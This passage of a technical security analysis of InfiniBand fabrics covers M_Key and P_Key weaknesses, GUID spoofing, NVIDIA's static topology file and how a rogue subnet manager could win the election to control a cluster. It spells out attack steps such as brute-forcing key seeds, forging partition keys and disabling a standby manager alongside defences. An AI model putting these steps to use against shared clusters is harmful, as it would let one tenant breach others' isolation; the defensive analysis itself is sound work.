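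The SM can also reveal the key during discovery. At level 2, a device will not identify itself unless the SM's request includes a key. If the fabric has one shared key, the SM's first query to a newly connected device could contain that key. Someone with a modified adapter that recorded incoming SMPs could then obtain it without breaking into anything. This is an inference from how discovery works, not a published attack.

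A similar problem arises when one SM contacts another to settle which should be master. Under the 2014 patent's scheme, an SM would not send a secret key to another SM until it had reason to trust the other. By default, it would trust switches and distrust host adapters, with exceptions listed by GUID. An SM at a port not yet discovered could be trusted if it presented a secret key that the first SM already knew. Alternatively, the two could use public-key cryptography, which lets each prove its identity without revealing a shared secret.

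#### A possible weakness in calculated keys

Separate keys solve most of the sharing problem, but NVIDIA's SM calculates them from one seed, so an attacker could try to guess the seed instead of a key. An attacker who had one port's key and GUID, and knew the hash function, could test possible seeds on their own computers without sending packets or causing violations or traps. Once they found a seed that produced the known key, they could calculate the keys of other devices and try one.

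A 64-bit seed is much easier to find by this kind of search than a 64-bit M_Key is to guess over the network. A tenant of a large AI cluster may be renting 1,000 graphics processors. If each could test 10 billion seeds a second, together they would find the seed in about 11 days on average.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack, which faces several obstacles. The attacker must first obtain one key. NVIDIA names SHA-512 as the function for scheduled key changes but does not name the function for the basic calculation from the configured seed. If that function is deliberately slow, the search would take much longer. A seed that the SM generates at random may also have more than 64 bits. Regular key changes help far more here than against guessing over the network. At the same speed, the attacker would have about a 5% chance of finding a 64-bit seed before a daily change replaced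 it.

#### Keys on the cable

The SM sends the M_Key over the cable in plain text whenever it uses the key. The Set command that changes the key also contains the new value in plain text, so an eavesdropper who stays in place can collect each new key.

Lee, Kim and Yousif, in *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture* (2005), warned that an attacker could capture packets on a link or at an adapter, and that a crashing switch might leak keys. They noted that giving adapter ports separate keys does not fundamentally solve the problem. Lee and Kim, in *A Comprehensive Framework for Enhancing Security in InfiniBand Architecture* (2007), described how the attacker could then put a captured key into their own packets, perhaps with a false source address to make them harder to trace. Both papers base their arguments on the packet format. Their simulations cover traffic floods and the overhead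 of defences, not key theft.

The number of keys an eavesdropper learns depends on where the tap is. A cable to one server carries the SMPs for that server's port, so with separate keys the eavesdropper learns only one. The cable next to the SM carries the keys for nearly everything. At level 2, OpenSM's light sweeps would expose the switches' keys on that cable within about 10 seconds, and the next heavy sweep would expose the adapters' keys. Someone who controls a switch could also collect the keys for devices beyond it. These are inferences from the routes SMPs take.

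Schmitt notes that an attacker can tap copper cables and that optical splitters are also available. He adds that a standard capture tool displays memory keys in plain text, but only to someone at one end of the connection or receiving a mirrored copy of the traffic. This observation is about data packets. A host's administrator may not be able to see M_Keys with the same tool, because an adapter's firmware may handle SMPs without passing them to the host.

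Lee and colleagues proposed replacing the 32-bit checksum that stays the same from end to end with a cryptographic tag calculated from the packet's contents and a secret. This would keep the packet format. With the fastest method they considered, an attacker would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of forging a valid tag, and a tag copied from one command would not work on a different one. An attacker could still replay the original packet unchanged, unless it also contained a sequence number or timestamp.

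Lee and Kim added encryption. In their simulation of a 16-node network, encryption and authentication increased latency by 12.4% for 64-byte packets and by 0.7% for 1,024-byte packets. Such an increase would matter little for management traffic, which is a tiny share of the total. But both papers assign the secrets to partitions or queue pairs, and partitions do not apply to SMPs, so the SM's commands would need a separate way to assign secrets. InfiniBand's keys still work as plain access tokens, according to NVIDIA's guidelines.

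#### Keys on disk

The most convenient copies are on the SM's machine, which holds either a shared M_Key in the configuration file or separate keys in a file that lists them by GUID. The sample of the second file in NVIDIA's diagnostic manual is unencrypted plain text.

An intruder on this machine can already issue commands through the SM, but the files let them continue from any other host that can send SMPs, even after the operator has removed their access to this one. An operator recovering from a break-in should therefore replace the keys and any fixed seed, but only after removing the intruder's access, because otherwise the intruder can read the replacements.

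If the operator has requested a random seed, the configuration file contains only that request and does not reveal the keys, but the list of generated keys is still on disk.

Diagnostic tools spread the key files further. NVIDIA's ibdiagnet accepts either a shared key or the path to a directory of key files on its command line, and one example in its manual uses a copy in the machine's temporary directory. Many Linux machines let users see the commands other users are running, and carelessly set permissions could let them read the copied files. An ordinary user could then learn the M_Key but would still need a way to send SMPs.

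NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation v2.24.0*, which covers a newer version of the tool, describes a single option for specifying a directory that can contain M_Keys and the keys for congestion control, performance monitoring and other services. This is convenient for administrators, but exposing the directory could compromise all those services at once.

No M_Key setting protects these files. The operator must restrict who can read them, and they can avoid many copies by running diagnostics on the SM's machine. Daily key changes limit the damage from a forgotten copy or an old backup, but they do not help if the diagnostic machine fetches the new files automatically and leaves them readable.

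## Partition keys: which traffic they separate and which they do not

A port's table of partition keys (P_Keys) determines which other ports it can exchange data with. The M_Key protects this table, along with other settings. In a cloud, partitions are the main barrier between different customers' servers.

### The matching rule

A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 are the partition number, and the top bit is the membership type, 1 for full and 0 for limited. A full member of partition 1 has the P_Key 0x8001, and a limited member has 0x0001. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 partition numbers, but zero is invalid and the highest, 0x7FFF, belongs to the default partition, which leaves 32,766 for other partitions.

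Two P_Keys, a and b, match if they have the same partition number and at least one of them is full:

(a mod 2^15 = b mod 2^15) and (a ≥ 2^15 or b ≥ 2^15)

Limited membership suits a shared service. If a storage server is a full member and its clients are limited members, each client can exchange data with the server but not with the other clients. Limited members can both send to and receive from full members. NVIDIA's guidelines state this correctly, but one of their examples describes limited members as only able to receive.

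A port can belong to several partitions, so its table can hold several P_Keys. Take a subnet with an SM and three hosts, where A and B belong to one customer and C to another:

| Port | Default partition | Customer's partition |
|---|---|---|
| SM | 0xFFFF | None |
| Host A | 0x7FFF | 0x8001 |
| Host B | 0x7FFF | 0x8001 |
| Host C | 0x7FFF | 0x8002 |

The SM can communicate with every host because its P_Key, 0xFFFF, has the same lower 15 bits as the hosts' 0x7FFF and gives it full membership. A and B match through 0x8001. A and C cannot exchange data because both are only limited members of the default partition (0x7FFF) and their other P_Keys have different partition numbers.

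### The path of a packet

Suppose a program on A sends data to B. The P_Key matters at four points:

1. *A's adapter.* The program's queue pair is set to a position in the adapter's P_Key table. The adapter looks up the value at that position, 0x8001, and writes it into the packet's header.
2. *The switch port next to A.* If inbound enforcement is on, the switch compares the P_Key with its own table for this port and discards the packet if it doesn't match.
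3. *The switch port next to B.* If outbound enforcement is on, this switch makes a similar comparison before it sends the packet out.
4. *B's adapter.* The adapter compares the P_Key with the one that the receiving queue pair uses. Queue pair 1, which receives GMPs, accepts any P_Key that matches an entry in the port's table.

Partition-key checks in switches are optional. A slide from the Internet Engineering Task Force's *InfiniBand Partitioning* lists partition support as required in adapters but optional in switches and routers. OpenSM turns on both inbound and outbound switch checks by default, and Debian's manual page shows that an administrator can choose just one or neither.

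The SM writes all these tables with SMPs. A design note for OpenSM specifies that a switch port next to a host should get the same P_Keys as the host, and points out that this can isolate unauthorised ports once M_Keys protect the tables. When the SM updates a table, it keeps existing P_Keys in the same positions so that queue pairs don't end up in the wrong partition.

If B's adapter finds a mismatch, it drops the packet without telling the sender, which eventually times out. According to RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)*, an article for programmers, the adapter also increments its bad P_Key counter, if it has one, and the receiving queue pair continues as before. The adapter may send the SM a trap, but the standard does not require this.

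### Guessing a P_Key

A P_Key is not secret. Every data packet carries it in plain text, and it has few possible values. At the 582,000 packets a second used earlier for M_Key guessing, an attacker could try all 32,768 partition numbers on one port in about 0.06 seconds, and on 1,000 ports in about a minute. The attacker would always set the top bit, which marks full membership, because a full P_Key matches both full and limited members. Ports don't answer wrong guesses, so any answer would reveal a correct one.

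This requires control over what the adapter writes into packets. Ordinary users on a host lack that control because their programs can only choose a position in the adapter's partition table. An administrator might get it by installing modified firmware, or by writing to the table if the M_Key is zero or known. OpenSM updates partition tables during heavy sweeps, so a false entry might last until the next heavy sweep.

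Suppose C's administrator adds 0x8001 to the adapter's table and sends packets with that P_Key to A. If switch enforcement is off, only A's adapter checks the packets, and it accepts them because its own table also contains 0x8001. A's replies carry 0x8001 too, and C's adapter accepts them because of the false entry. The two customers are no longer separated, even though A's adapter is working as designed. This is an inference from where the checks take place, not a published attack.

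Inbound enforcement at the switch port next to C stops this. That port's table contains only 0x7FFF and 0x8002, and C's administrator would need the switch's M_Key to change it. Outbound enforcement alone would not help, because the table at the port next to A contains A's P_Keys, and the false packet matches one of them.

| Switch enforcement | C sends its own P_Key, 0x8002, to A | C sends A's P_Key, 0x8001, to A |
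|---|---|---|
| Off | A's adapter drops it | A accepts it |
| Outbound only | The switch port next to A drops it | A accepts it |
| Inbound only | A's adapter drops it | The switch port next to C drops it |
| Both | The switch port next to A drops it | The switch port next to C drops it |

OpenSM nearly lost inbound enforcement in 2007, when a developer proposed turning on only outbound enforcement because inbound enforcement seemed to drop valid packets from limited members. In *[PATCH] opensm/osm_pkey_mgr.c* (2007), Rosenstock replied that inbound enforcement was more useful and that outbound enforcement added little to it. He first thought the switch port would need a full P_Key to accept a limited member's packets, but then found a rule in the specification under which a limited P_Key was enough.

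He does not say in his email whether the switch also checks the top bit. If it did not, C's administrator could send packets with 0xFFFF, which would get past the switch port next to C and match the 0x7FFF on every host. The administrator would not need to guess this value, because the standard fixes it. Oracle says its switches reject packets that deviate from the port's programmed entries, which suggests that they would block these packets. An operator with other equipment would do well to test whether it blocks them too.

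Passing the P_Key check does not by itself give an attacker access to a server's memory. Queue pairs that accept packets from many senders also check a queue key, connected queue pairs check the sequence number, and remote memory access requires a memory key. Lee and colleagues argue that if an attacker already has the memory key, the P_Key is the only other key needed to read or write that memory over a connected queue pair.

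### The default partition

Hosts need to share a partition with the SM because partition checks apply to GMPs, including requests to the SA. The default partition exists for this purpose. Every device belongs to it, so it could also let hosts bypass the separation between the other partitions.

Hosts that are limited members of the default partition cannot use it to communicate with each other. In a subnet with 1,000 hosts and one SM, limited membership allows only the 1,000 pairs of a host and the SM to communicate through that partition. If the hosts are full members, all 500,500 pairs of ports can communicate, and the customers' own partitions no longer isolate customers from each other.

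An operator can easily give hosts full membership by accident. OpenSM always creates the default partition and makes its own port a full member. If a partition configuration file exists, hosts it does not mention become limited members. If the file is missing or unreadable, all hosts become full members. Deleting the file or setting the wrong permissions on it could therefore let all hosts on the fabric communicate with each other the next time the SM loads its configuration. OpenSM would be safer if it fell back on limited membership or kept the last working configuration.

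The defaults also vary within NVIDIA's products. According to NVIDIA's manual, a port listed in UFM's partition file is a limited member unless the file specifies otherwise. But sample output in NVIDIA's switch manual shows a default partition with all ports as full members. An administrator can check that a host is only a limited member of the default partition by reading its P_Key table, which should contain 0x7FFF and not 0xFFFF.

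Limited membership protects hosts from each other but does not protect the SM from them, since any limited member can still send it GMPs.

### What partitions leave open

Since SMPs are exempt from partition checks, C's administrator could still reconfigure A's adapter unless an M_Key or a block on SMPs at C prevents it. Someone who controls the SM can also rewrite the partition tables.

P_Keys do not protect members of a partition from each other. If each cloud customer has a separate partition, an intruder on one server can reach the same customer's other servers but not those of other customers. On a supercomputer where all users share one partition, P_Keys do not separate them. NVIDIA describes queue keys as an extra layer of security within a partition, but these also cross the network in plain text.

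P_Keys do not hide data either. Without encryption, an attacker who controls a switch or adapter could read all the data that passes through it, as Lee and Kim point out.

Partitions do not divide bandwidth. Packets from different partitions can share links and buffers, so one customer's traffic can slow down another's. OpenSM's design note proposed a later phase in which the SM would associate links with particular partitions, but left the method undecided.

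### Floods of packets with invalid P_Keys

If switches do not check P_Keys, a packet with an invalid P_Key crosses the whole fabric and uses link capacity before the receiving adapter drops it. Lee and colleagues, from Texas A&M University and Intel, simulated an attacker who exploits this.

The model had 16 hosts, divided at random into four partitions, in a mesh of five-port switches with links of 2.5 gigabits per second. Normal hosts sent packets within their own partitions, while one to four attackers sent packets to random hosts at full link speed. The normal traffic was either real-time, with higher priority, or best-effort, with lower priority.

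With no attackers, real-time packets waited about 5 microseconds in the sender's adapter and took about 20 microseconds to cross the network. One attacker increased the wait by up to 50 microseconds, and with more attackers it reached about 100. The crossing time changed little because an InfiniBand link accepts a packet only when there is buffer space at the other end, so new packets wait at the sender when the network is congested.

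In their follow-up paper, Lee and Kim report that total latency rose 6-fold for real-time traffic and 18-fold for best-effort traffic. In the introduction, they describe a slowdown of up to two orders of magnitude (100-fold), but these results do not support that.

These numbers are hard to apply to a modern cluster. The four attackers were a quarter of the simulated hosts, whereas one compromised server among thousands has a tiny share of the total bandwidth, though it could still congest the links near a chosen target. Modern links are also more than 100 times faster, but this helps the attacker as much as everyone else.

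#### Three ways to filter

Lee and colleagues compared three designs for dropping these packets at the switches:

- With *duplicate tables*, every switch stores the P_Keys of all the hosts and checks each packet at every hop.
- With *ingress filtering*, only the switch next to the sender checks the packet, using a table for that host.
- With *stateful ingress filtering*, the switch next to the sender starts checking only after an attack begins. A receiving adapter sends the SM a trap, and the SM tells the sender's switch which P_Key to block. The switch stops filtering once the invalid packets have ceased for some time.

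Duplicate tables need far more memory than ingress filtering. With s switches and n hosts that each belong to p partitions, duplicate tables need n × p × s entries in total, while ingress filtering needs n × p. For 50 switches and 1,000 hosts in two partitions each, that is 100,000 entries compared with 2,000.

All three designs kept delays well below those of the unfiltered network. Lee and colleagues preferred stateful filtering, but outside the attack it reduced the average delay by only about 4%, from 14.19 microseconds with ordinary ingress filtering to 13.65. When the network was 40% or 50% loaded, stateful filtering did worse than ordinary ingress filtering because the flood continued until the SM reacted.

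Stateful filtering also relies on a trap that devices don't have to send, and on the packet's source address, which an attacker can forge. The SM might then filter the wrong host's port. To solve this, Lee and Kim proposed that switches use spare header bits to record how far a packet has travelled. In a grid, for example, a host at (2,3) that receives a packet with a recorded distance of (1,2) can subtract that distance from its own position and trace the sender to (1,1).

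Ordinary ingress filtering seems a better choice for security than stateful filtering. It works from the first packet and does not need a trap or a truthful source address. It also stops an attacker who already knows another partition's P_Key. Stateful filtering may never start against such an attacker, because a matching P_Key causes no trap. Ordinary filtering added a delay of about half a microsecond in a simulation of 2005 hardware, which is small enough to accept for this protection.

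Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of ingress filtering stops a flood that uses the attacker's own valid P_Key. C could send packets with 0x8002 to A, and they would cross the fabric before A's adapter or the switch port next to A dropped them.

### The 2018 Linux patch

Rejected packets can cause trouble even without an attacker. Bugge (2018), an Oracle engineer, reported in *[PATCH IB/core 0/2] Do not form IB connections between limited partition members* that systems with partitions could send OpenSM too many traps about P_Key violations. He considered this close to a denial-of-service attack. The traps also filled OpenSM's logs, which made important messages hard to find.

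The traps came from connections that Linux could set up between two limited members of the same partition. These connections could never work, because the data packets the members sent each other were P_Key violations. The connection request got through because, on the adapters Bugge described, it carried the default partition's P_Key. In the request, Linux listed the P_Key for the data as a full-member key, even if the sender was only a limited member.

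Bugge's patch put the sender's real P_Key in the request, so that the receiver could refuse the connection if both sides were limited members. Jason Gunthorpe, a maintainer of Linux's InfiniBand code, objected that the fix belonged on the sending side. He wanted the request to travel with the same P_Key as the data, in which case the normal check would drop it. Bugge replied that this wouldn't help him, because dropping the request would also cause a trap. The discussion ended without Gunthorpe accepting the patch.

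It also revealed a problem with virtual machines that share an adapter port. The port's table must cover them all, and queue pair 1 accepts a GMP that matches any entry. A GMP meant for a virtual machine with limited membership could therefore pass the adapter's check if another virtual machine on the same server is a full member. Gunthorpe insisted that the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, must block such packets. He also suggested putting the SM's machines in every partition and reserving the default partition for network management.

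If a software fault can cause this many traps, a hostile host could presumably do it deliberately. NVIDIA's switches have an option, off by default, that lets the SM disable ports that send traps too often. But if only the receiving adapters check P_Keys, the traps come from the attacker's targets, and the SM might disconnect them instead of the attacker. Inbound enforcement should prevent this, because the switch next to the attacker detects the violation. The risk follows from the design, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it.

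### Enforcement in current clusters

NVIDIA's guidelines describe P_Key checks in both adapters and switches, but the operator must make sure the switch checks are on. Oracle uses the switch checks in both directions on its GB200 clusters. When a switch drops a packet for a wrong P_Key, it sends a trap that alerts Oracle's staff. The adapters accept only firmware with a valid signature, so a customer with administrator rights cannot install a version that ignores the partition table.

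Oracle gives each customer's cluster its own P_Key. When Oracle adds a server, its control software adds the GUIDs of the server's adapters to the SM's list for that partition. The SM then updates the P_Key tables in the adapters and the neighbouring switch ports. The server becomes a full member of the customer's partition and a limited member of the default one. Oracle removes the GUIDs when the customer gives up the server, and regularly compares the SM's list with its own records.

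The switch checks are therefore only as reliable as the GUIDs on that list. If an administrator gave an adapter a GUID from another customer's partition, the SM might load that customer's P_Key into both the adapter and the switch port that checks the adapter's traffic.

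## Forged hardware identifiers and the fixed topology file

The SM assigns partitions by GUID, and it reads each GUID from what the device itself reports. An attacker who forges another host's GUID could therefore receive that host's partitions, even where the switches check P_Keys.

### Warren's demonstration

In *InfiniBand Primer and Basic Fabric Attacks*, a paper for a security certification, Warren (2012) showed that one server could take over another's identity on the network. The hypothetical attacker wanted files or databases that an operator shared only with certain hosts. OpenSM managed the test network, which had nine hosts on a switch from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA).

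The attacker first needed the victim's GUIDs, which a standard diagnostic tool listed along with all the others. M_Keys at protection level 2 or a block on SMPs would stop this tool, but an attacker might still guess a GUID, because adapters bought together can have neighbouring numbers. In Warren's listing, the GUIDs of four hosts all fall within 264 of each other.

The attacking server had an older Mellanox adapter, the InfiniHost III Ex, which stored four GUIDs: one for the adapter, one for each of its two ports and one for the whole system. As the server's administrator, Warren used the manufacturer's firmware tool to replace them, then rebooted the server to apply the change.

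The victim had to be offline first. Shutting down its operating system might not be enough, because Warren reports that on some production systems the adapter stays visible until the server loses power completely. OpenSM's log shows what happened in each case:

| Event | What the SM logged |
|---|---|
| The victim goes offline | A link change at the switch, and the removal of the victim's GUID and its LID, 15 |
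| The attacker reboots with the victim's GUID | The removal of the attacker's old GUID and LID, 65, and 80 seconds later a new port with the victim's GUID and LID 15 |
| The attacker joins while the victim is online | A duplicated node, the paths to switch ports 9 and 10, and a fatal error |

In the second case, the attacker received the victim's address because OpenSM tries to give a returning GUID the LID it had before. The SM declared the subnet up 26 milliseconds after the switch reported the new link, and it logged no error. The only clue in the log was the name of the attacker's server beside LID 15, but an attacker could presumably change that name too. A fresh scan would also have shown that the GUID had moved from port 9 to port 10.

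The error in the third case is hard to miss, but it does not prove an attack, because OpenSM uses the same message for a wiring fault on wide links.

Warren demonstrated taking on the victim's network identity but did not go on to open the victim's files. Storage that also required a password or a cryptographic credential would still have refused the attacker. The paper doesn't cover partitions either, but the way the SM assigns P_Keys implies that an impostor would receive the victim's.

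The impostor might also receive the victim's M_Key. With per-port keys, NVIDIA's SM calculates each key from the port's GUID, so it would probably install the victim's key on the impostor's adapter. If the impostor could read the key there, they could use it against the victim's real port until the SM next changed the keys. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack, and an adapter that hides the key from its host would prevent it.

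In 2019, Schmitt tried to repeat Warren's experiment on a newer adapter but did not complete it. The firmware tool still had options for changing GUIDs, but the directory from which Warren had loaded the firmware no longer existed, and a search of the system found no obvious replacement. This is little evidence of how well the adapter was protected, because Warren had downloaded the firmware from the manufacturer's website.

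Schmitt also tried to forge a LID. He gave himself permission to edit the file in which Linux displays the LID, but its contents did not change. An attempt through the programming interface also failed, because the adapter would not create a queue pair from incorrect values. These failures are expected, since the SM assigns LIDs and the host only reads them.

### Who can change a GUID

Published claims about GUID spoofing conflict. NVIDIA's blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes GUIDs as hard-coded, which makes spoofing "nearly impossible". But NVIDIA's guidelines, *Security in InfiniBand*, state that devices keep their GUIDs in flash memory, and that an adapter the operator does not trust may report a false GUID or falsely identify itself as a switch. Oracle found that a tenant with administrator rights over a server can change its adapters'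 GUIDs.

The blog post's claim that spoofing is close to impossible is reasonable for an ordinary user on a host, whose programs have no access to the adapter's firmware settings. But an administrator or a bare-metal tenant can change those settings unless something in the adapter prevents it, and a person with physical access can program an adapter elsewhere and then plug it in. The post also recommends a defence against spoofed devices, which would hardly be necessary if the claim were true in general.

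Forging a GUID still takes more work than forging an Ethernet address. Warren notes that a Linux administrator can change an Ethernet address with one command, whereas changing a GUID requires a firmware change and a reboot. Oracle says that GUIDs can be changed "unlike MAC addresses" (the Ethernet equivalent), which is hard to reconcile with Warren's example.

Oracle does not say whether requiring signed firmware would alone stop a tenant from changing the GUIDs. A firmware signature does not necessarily cover the identifiers stored beside the firmware, and Oracle added a separate defence against spoofing.

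### Duplicates and the innocent host

NVIDIA's SM detects devices with duplicate GUIDs and isolates them by not configuring them. An impostor therefore cannot share the victim's GUID while the victim is online.

But the SM can't determine which device is the original, so it isolates both. An attacker could therefore copy a GUID just to disconnect the original device.

A cloud tenant who wants the victim's access usually has to wait for a fault or maintenance to take the victim offline, because they can't switch off another customer's server. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption needs the victim online, which it normally is. The attacker loses the use of their own adapter during the attack, but could presumably choose a new victim by changing the GUID again, or use several adapters to disconnect several victims at once. NVIDIA and Oracle both warn that duplicates can harm an innocent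 host, but neither reports an attack of this kind.

A duplicate GUID might also stop the SM. OpenSM labelled the duplicate in Warren's test as fatal, and NVIDIA's SM exits by default on fatal problems during initialisation. NVIDIA's guidelines describe isolation instead of an exit, so current versions probably keep running. This is worth confirming on a test network, because if the SM does exit, one forged GUID could leave the whole fabric without a manager.

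According to NVIDIA's *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes*, the SM began reporting duplicate hardware identifiers to UFM in version 5.10, and NVIDIA corrected their classification to security events in the next version. An operator who sees one of these events should check both ports before deciding which host is responsible.

### The static topology file

The SM could identify the impostor if it had a record of where each GUID belonged. Warren suggested recording which host is on which switch port and raising an alert when a GUID moves. Debian's *IBDM Topology File* describes a similar check in an older diagnostic package. The software compares a file of expected connections with the ones it discovers and reports missing cables and wrong connections, but such reports help only if someone acts on them.

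Schmitt found no way to make OpenSM refuse a new host. NVIDIA has since added one to its own SM, the static topology file, which lists every permitted link. Each entry has six fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Switch GUID | The switch at one end of the link |
| Port | The port number on that switch |
| Neighbour GUID | The device that should be at the other end |
| Neighbour port | The port number on that device |
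| Neighbour type | Switch, HCA or Any |
| Link state | Active, No-discover or Disabled |

The SM still discovers the network by querying devices, but it now compares their responses with the file. It repeats the comparison during its regular sweeps.

#### One forged adapter

Suppose host A is on port 9 of a switch and host C, which belongs to another customer, is on port 10. The file lists A's GUID at port 9 and C's at port 10, both with the type HCA. C's administrator writes A's GUID into C's adapter and reboots:

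1. C's link goes down and comes back up. The switch sends the SM a trap, which triggers a heavy sweep.
2. The SM queries the device on port 10, which replies with A's GUID.
3. The file lists C's GUID for that port, so the SM does not configure the device, and it notifies UFM.
4. The answer from port 9 matches its entry, so A keeps its address and its partitions.

The file makes a difference whether or not A is online:

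| | A is online | A is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Without the file | The SM isolates both A and C | C receives A's LID and partitions |
| With the file | The SM rejects only C | The SM rejects C |

If C's adapter kept its own GUID but reported itself as a switch, the type field would reveal the mismatch. Without this check, the adapter could presumably report nonexistent devices behind itself, and the SM would add them to its map. The check requires a specific type, but every line of the sample file in NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API* uses Any, which accepts both kinds of device. An operator who copied that pattern would lose this check.

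NVIDIA's guidelines let the operator choose whether to ignore or isolate a device that is not in the file, while Oracle says that the SM immediately disables a mismatched link. In each case the impostor gets no address or partition. But a link that the SM only ignores may still carry SMPs, because the SM uses them to query devices it has not yet configured. C might then still be able to send commands to the switch, and only the M_Key would protect the switch's settings. Disabling the port looks safer, although this is an inference from the design.

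#### Switching it on and keeping it current

UFM does not use the file by default. The operator has to enable it in UFM's configuration and restart UFM, which then changes the SM's own settings. If the file is missing or empty, the SM goes back to ordinary discovery and accepts any device that answers correctly. Deleting this one file therefore removes the protection, and OpenSM has the same kind of weakness when its partition file is missing. An operator should monitor the file as well as the setting that enables it.

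UFM can generate the file from the current network. This saves a great deal of typing, but the file would then list any impostor already on the network as a legitimate device. An independent record, such as the factory inventory Oracle uses, avoids this problem.

Somebody must update the file whenever an adapter is replaced, because the new adapter has a different GUID and the SM keeps the repaired server off the network until the file is corrected. If 2% of the adapters in a cluster of 10,000 needed replacing each year, the file would need about four corrections a week. A technician who accidentally swapped two cables would also disconnect both servers, whereas ordinary discovery would adjust to the change.

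UFM can compare the topology file with the fabric and list the ports where the adapter has changed, giving the expected GUID and the one it found. It can also update the file to match the current hardware and have the SM reload it.

That last step could undo the protection, because a forged GUID and a repair both appear in the comparison as a different adapter on a known port. If an administrator accepted all the changes after maintenance, C's false GUID could enter the file too. The administrator could catch it by checking whether the repair records show a replacement at port 10 and whether the new GUID already appears elsewhere in the file. In this example it does, because A's GUID is still listed at port 9.

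#### An attacker at the expected port

Checking a device against the fixed topology file shows whether its reported identifiers match its position, but cannot prove which device reported them. A person with physical access could unplug device A from port 9, connect their own adapter there and give it A's GUID. Every field would match the file, so the subnet manager would configure the adapter as A. No duplicate GUID would appear on the fabric unless someone reconnected the original device.

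The substitution would still interrupt the link, so the log would contain a link change. An operator could investigate link changes that didn't coincide with scheduled work on the server, but links on a large network also drop for harmless reasons. Only a cryptographic check of the adapter's identity would confirm whether the adapter was genuine, and InfiniBand's discovery process doesn't include one.

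The file also does not restrict an attacker who has taken over A itself, because A's location still matches its entry in the file. The file depends on switches to report their own identities and ports accurately. A compromised switch could presumably present a forged adapter as the expected one, although nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

NVIDIA's SM also has a tenant manager, off by default, which prevents one tenant from using GUIDs assigned to another. The release notes do not explain how it determines which tenant a device belongs to.

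### Virtual machines and their GUIDs

One physical adapter can appear to a server as several, so that each virtual machine gets its own. Each virtual adapter has its own GUID, which the SM can use to assign partitions. The topology file lists only the physical device at the end of each cable, so checking the fabric against it would not reveal a forged virtual GUID behind an expected adapter.

The administrator of a virtual machine usually cannot forge its GUID. Telescope's *InfiniBand Configuration*, a guide for administrators, advises setting the GUID on the host before assigning the virtual adapter to the guest, because the guest is not usually allowed to change it. The greater risk is an attacker who controls the host, who could give one of their virtual adapters a GUID that belongs to a virtual machine on another server.

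To prevent this, UFM accepts a mapping that ties virtual GUIDs to physical ones. If the mapping places a virtual GUID behind A's adapter, the same GUID behind C's adapter is a mismatch. NVIDIA does not describe what happens next, but the SM would presumably refuse to configure the virtual port. The mapping cannot stop an attacker who controls A's host from swapping GUIDs among the virtual machines there, because it places all of those GUIDs behind the same adapter.

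Hosts can also register additional GUIDs by sending a request to the SA. The *Security Features* chapter of NVIDIA's UFM manual describes settings that refuse such requests if they come from untrusted senders or virtual ports, or are made on behalf of another port. These settings work only with a stricter SA mode that is off by default. The manual also contradicts itself about what happens when the setting for untrusted senders is false, so an operator would need to test it. OpenSM can instead form the additional GUID from a fixed prefix and a byte that the operator configures.

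By default, the SA also checks requests that contain both the sender's LID and its GID, a longer address made up of a subnet prefix and a GUID. It drops any request whose LID and GID do not belong to the same port. This catches a host that puts another host's GUID in a request, but it would not have caught Warren's attacker, who had inherited both the victim's GUID and LID.

An operator who rents out only whole servers may not need virtual adapters. NVIDIA's SM enables them by default on every port that supports them, and turning them off would leave fewer identities to check.

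## How a rogue subnet manager can take over

Checks on GUIDs and cabling protect a fabric only while the operator's own SM is managing it. An attacker who replaces that SM with a rogue one can assign addresses, routes and partitions, provided that the switches and adapters accept its commands. InfiniBand lets any port that can send and receive SMPs host an SM, and if there are several, an election decides which one manages the fabric.

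### The election

An SM is always in one of four states: discovering, standby, master or not active. OpenSM's source file *osm sm state mgr* handles the transitions between them. A newly started SM is in the discovering state. As it maps the subnet, it requests a short record called SMInfo from every other SM it finds. The record contains that SM's GUID, priority, state and SM_Key (a value that SMs share to recognise each other).

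The SM with the highest priority, from 0 to 15, wins the election, and ties go to the one with the lowest GUID. According to notes in a CentOS Linux configuration file, OpenSM's default priority makes it try to become the main SM, so an administrator who wants it to be a backup has to change the setting.

A new subnet manager that finds a running master goes into standby, even if its own priority is higher. On its next sweep, the master finds the newcomer and compares the newcomer's record with its own. If the newcomer ranks higher, the master sends it a handover message and goes into standby. The newcomer then becomes master and reconfigures the whole subnet.

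An SM in standby polls the master by requesting its SMInfo at regular intervals. If too many polls in a row go unanswered, it starts discovering again, and becomes master if it finds no other master and no SM that ranks higher. In OpenSM's code, with an interval of T seconds and a retry limit of n, this begins at the following time after the master falls silent:

between (n + 1) × T and (n + 2) × T seconds

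For example, with an interval of 10 seconds and a limit of 4, the standby waits 50 to 60 seconds before it starts mapping the subnet.

### Two legitimate managers and a rogue

Suppose an operator runs two SMs, A and B, and an attacker with administrator rights on a server starts a third, R. The operator has set no M_Key, SM_Key or list of permitted SMs.

| SM | Run by | Priority | End of GUID |
|---|---|---|---|
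| A | Operator, as the main SM | 15 | 50 |
| B | Operator, as the backup | 14 | 40 |
| R | Attacker | 15 | 30 |

1. A starts, finds no other SM and becomes master.
2. B starts, finds A, goes into standby and polls A.
3. R starts, finds A and also goes into standby.
4. A's next sweep finds R. Their priorities are equal and R has the lower GUID, so A hands over to R.
5. R becomes master, and A polls R. B keeps polling A and accepts its answers, because A still ranks above B.

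R has followed every rule. The operator can't fix this by raising A's priority, because it is already at the maximum. Giving A an adapter with a very low GUID would help, but an attacker who can change their own adapter's GUID could choose a lower one. Schmitt speculated that a well-resourced group might manufacture counterfeit adapters with extremely low GUIDs to win elections, though this would be unnecessary where an adapter's firmware settings can be changed.

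Now suppose R's priority is only 10. R loses to A and, if A fails, to B. An attacker could make B inactive by sending it a message that disables an SM. In OpenSM's source code, a standby SM accepts this message if the sender claims to be the master and, where the standby's port has an M_Key, includes that key. The code does not check the SM_Key for this message. B would then stay inactive until another message returned it to standby.

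A master rejects the same message, so the attacker would have to silence A some other way. But a master accepts a handover message and responds with a heavy sweep, so repeated false handovers might keep it busy. Both attacks are inferences from the code, and nobody appears to have demonstrated them.

### Three routes to control

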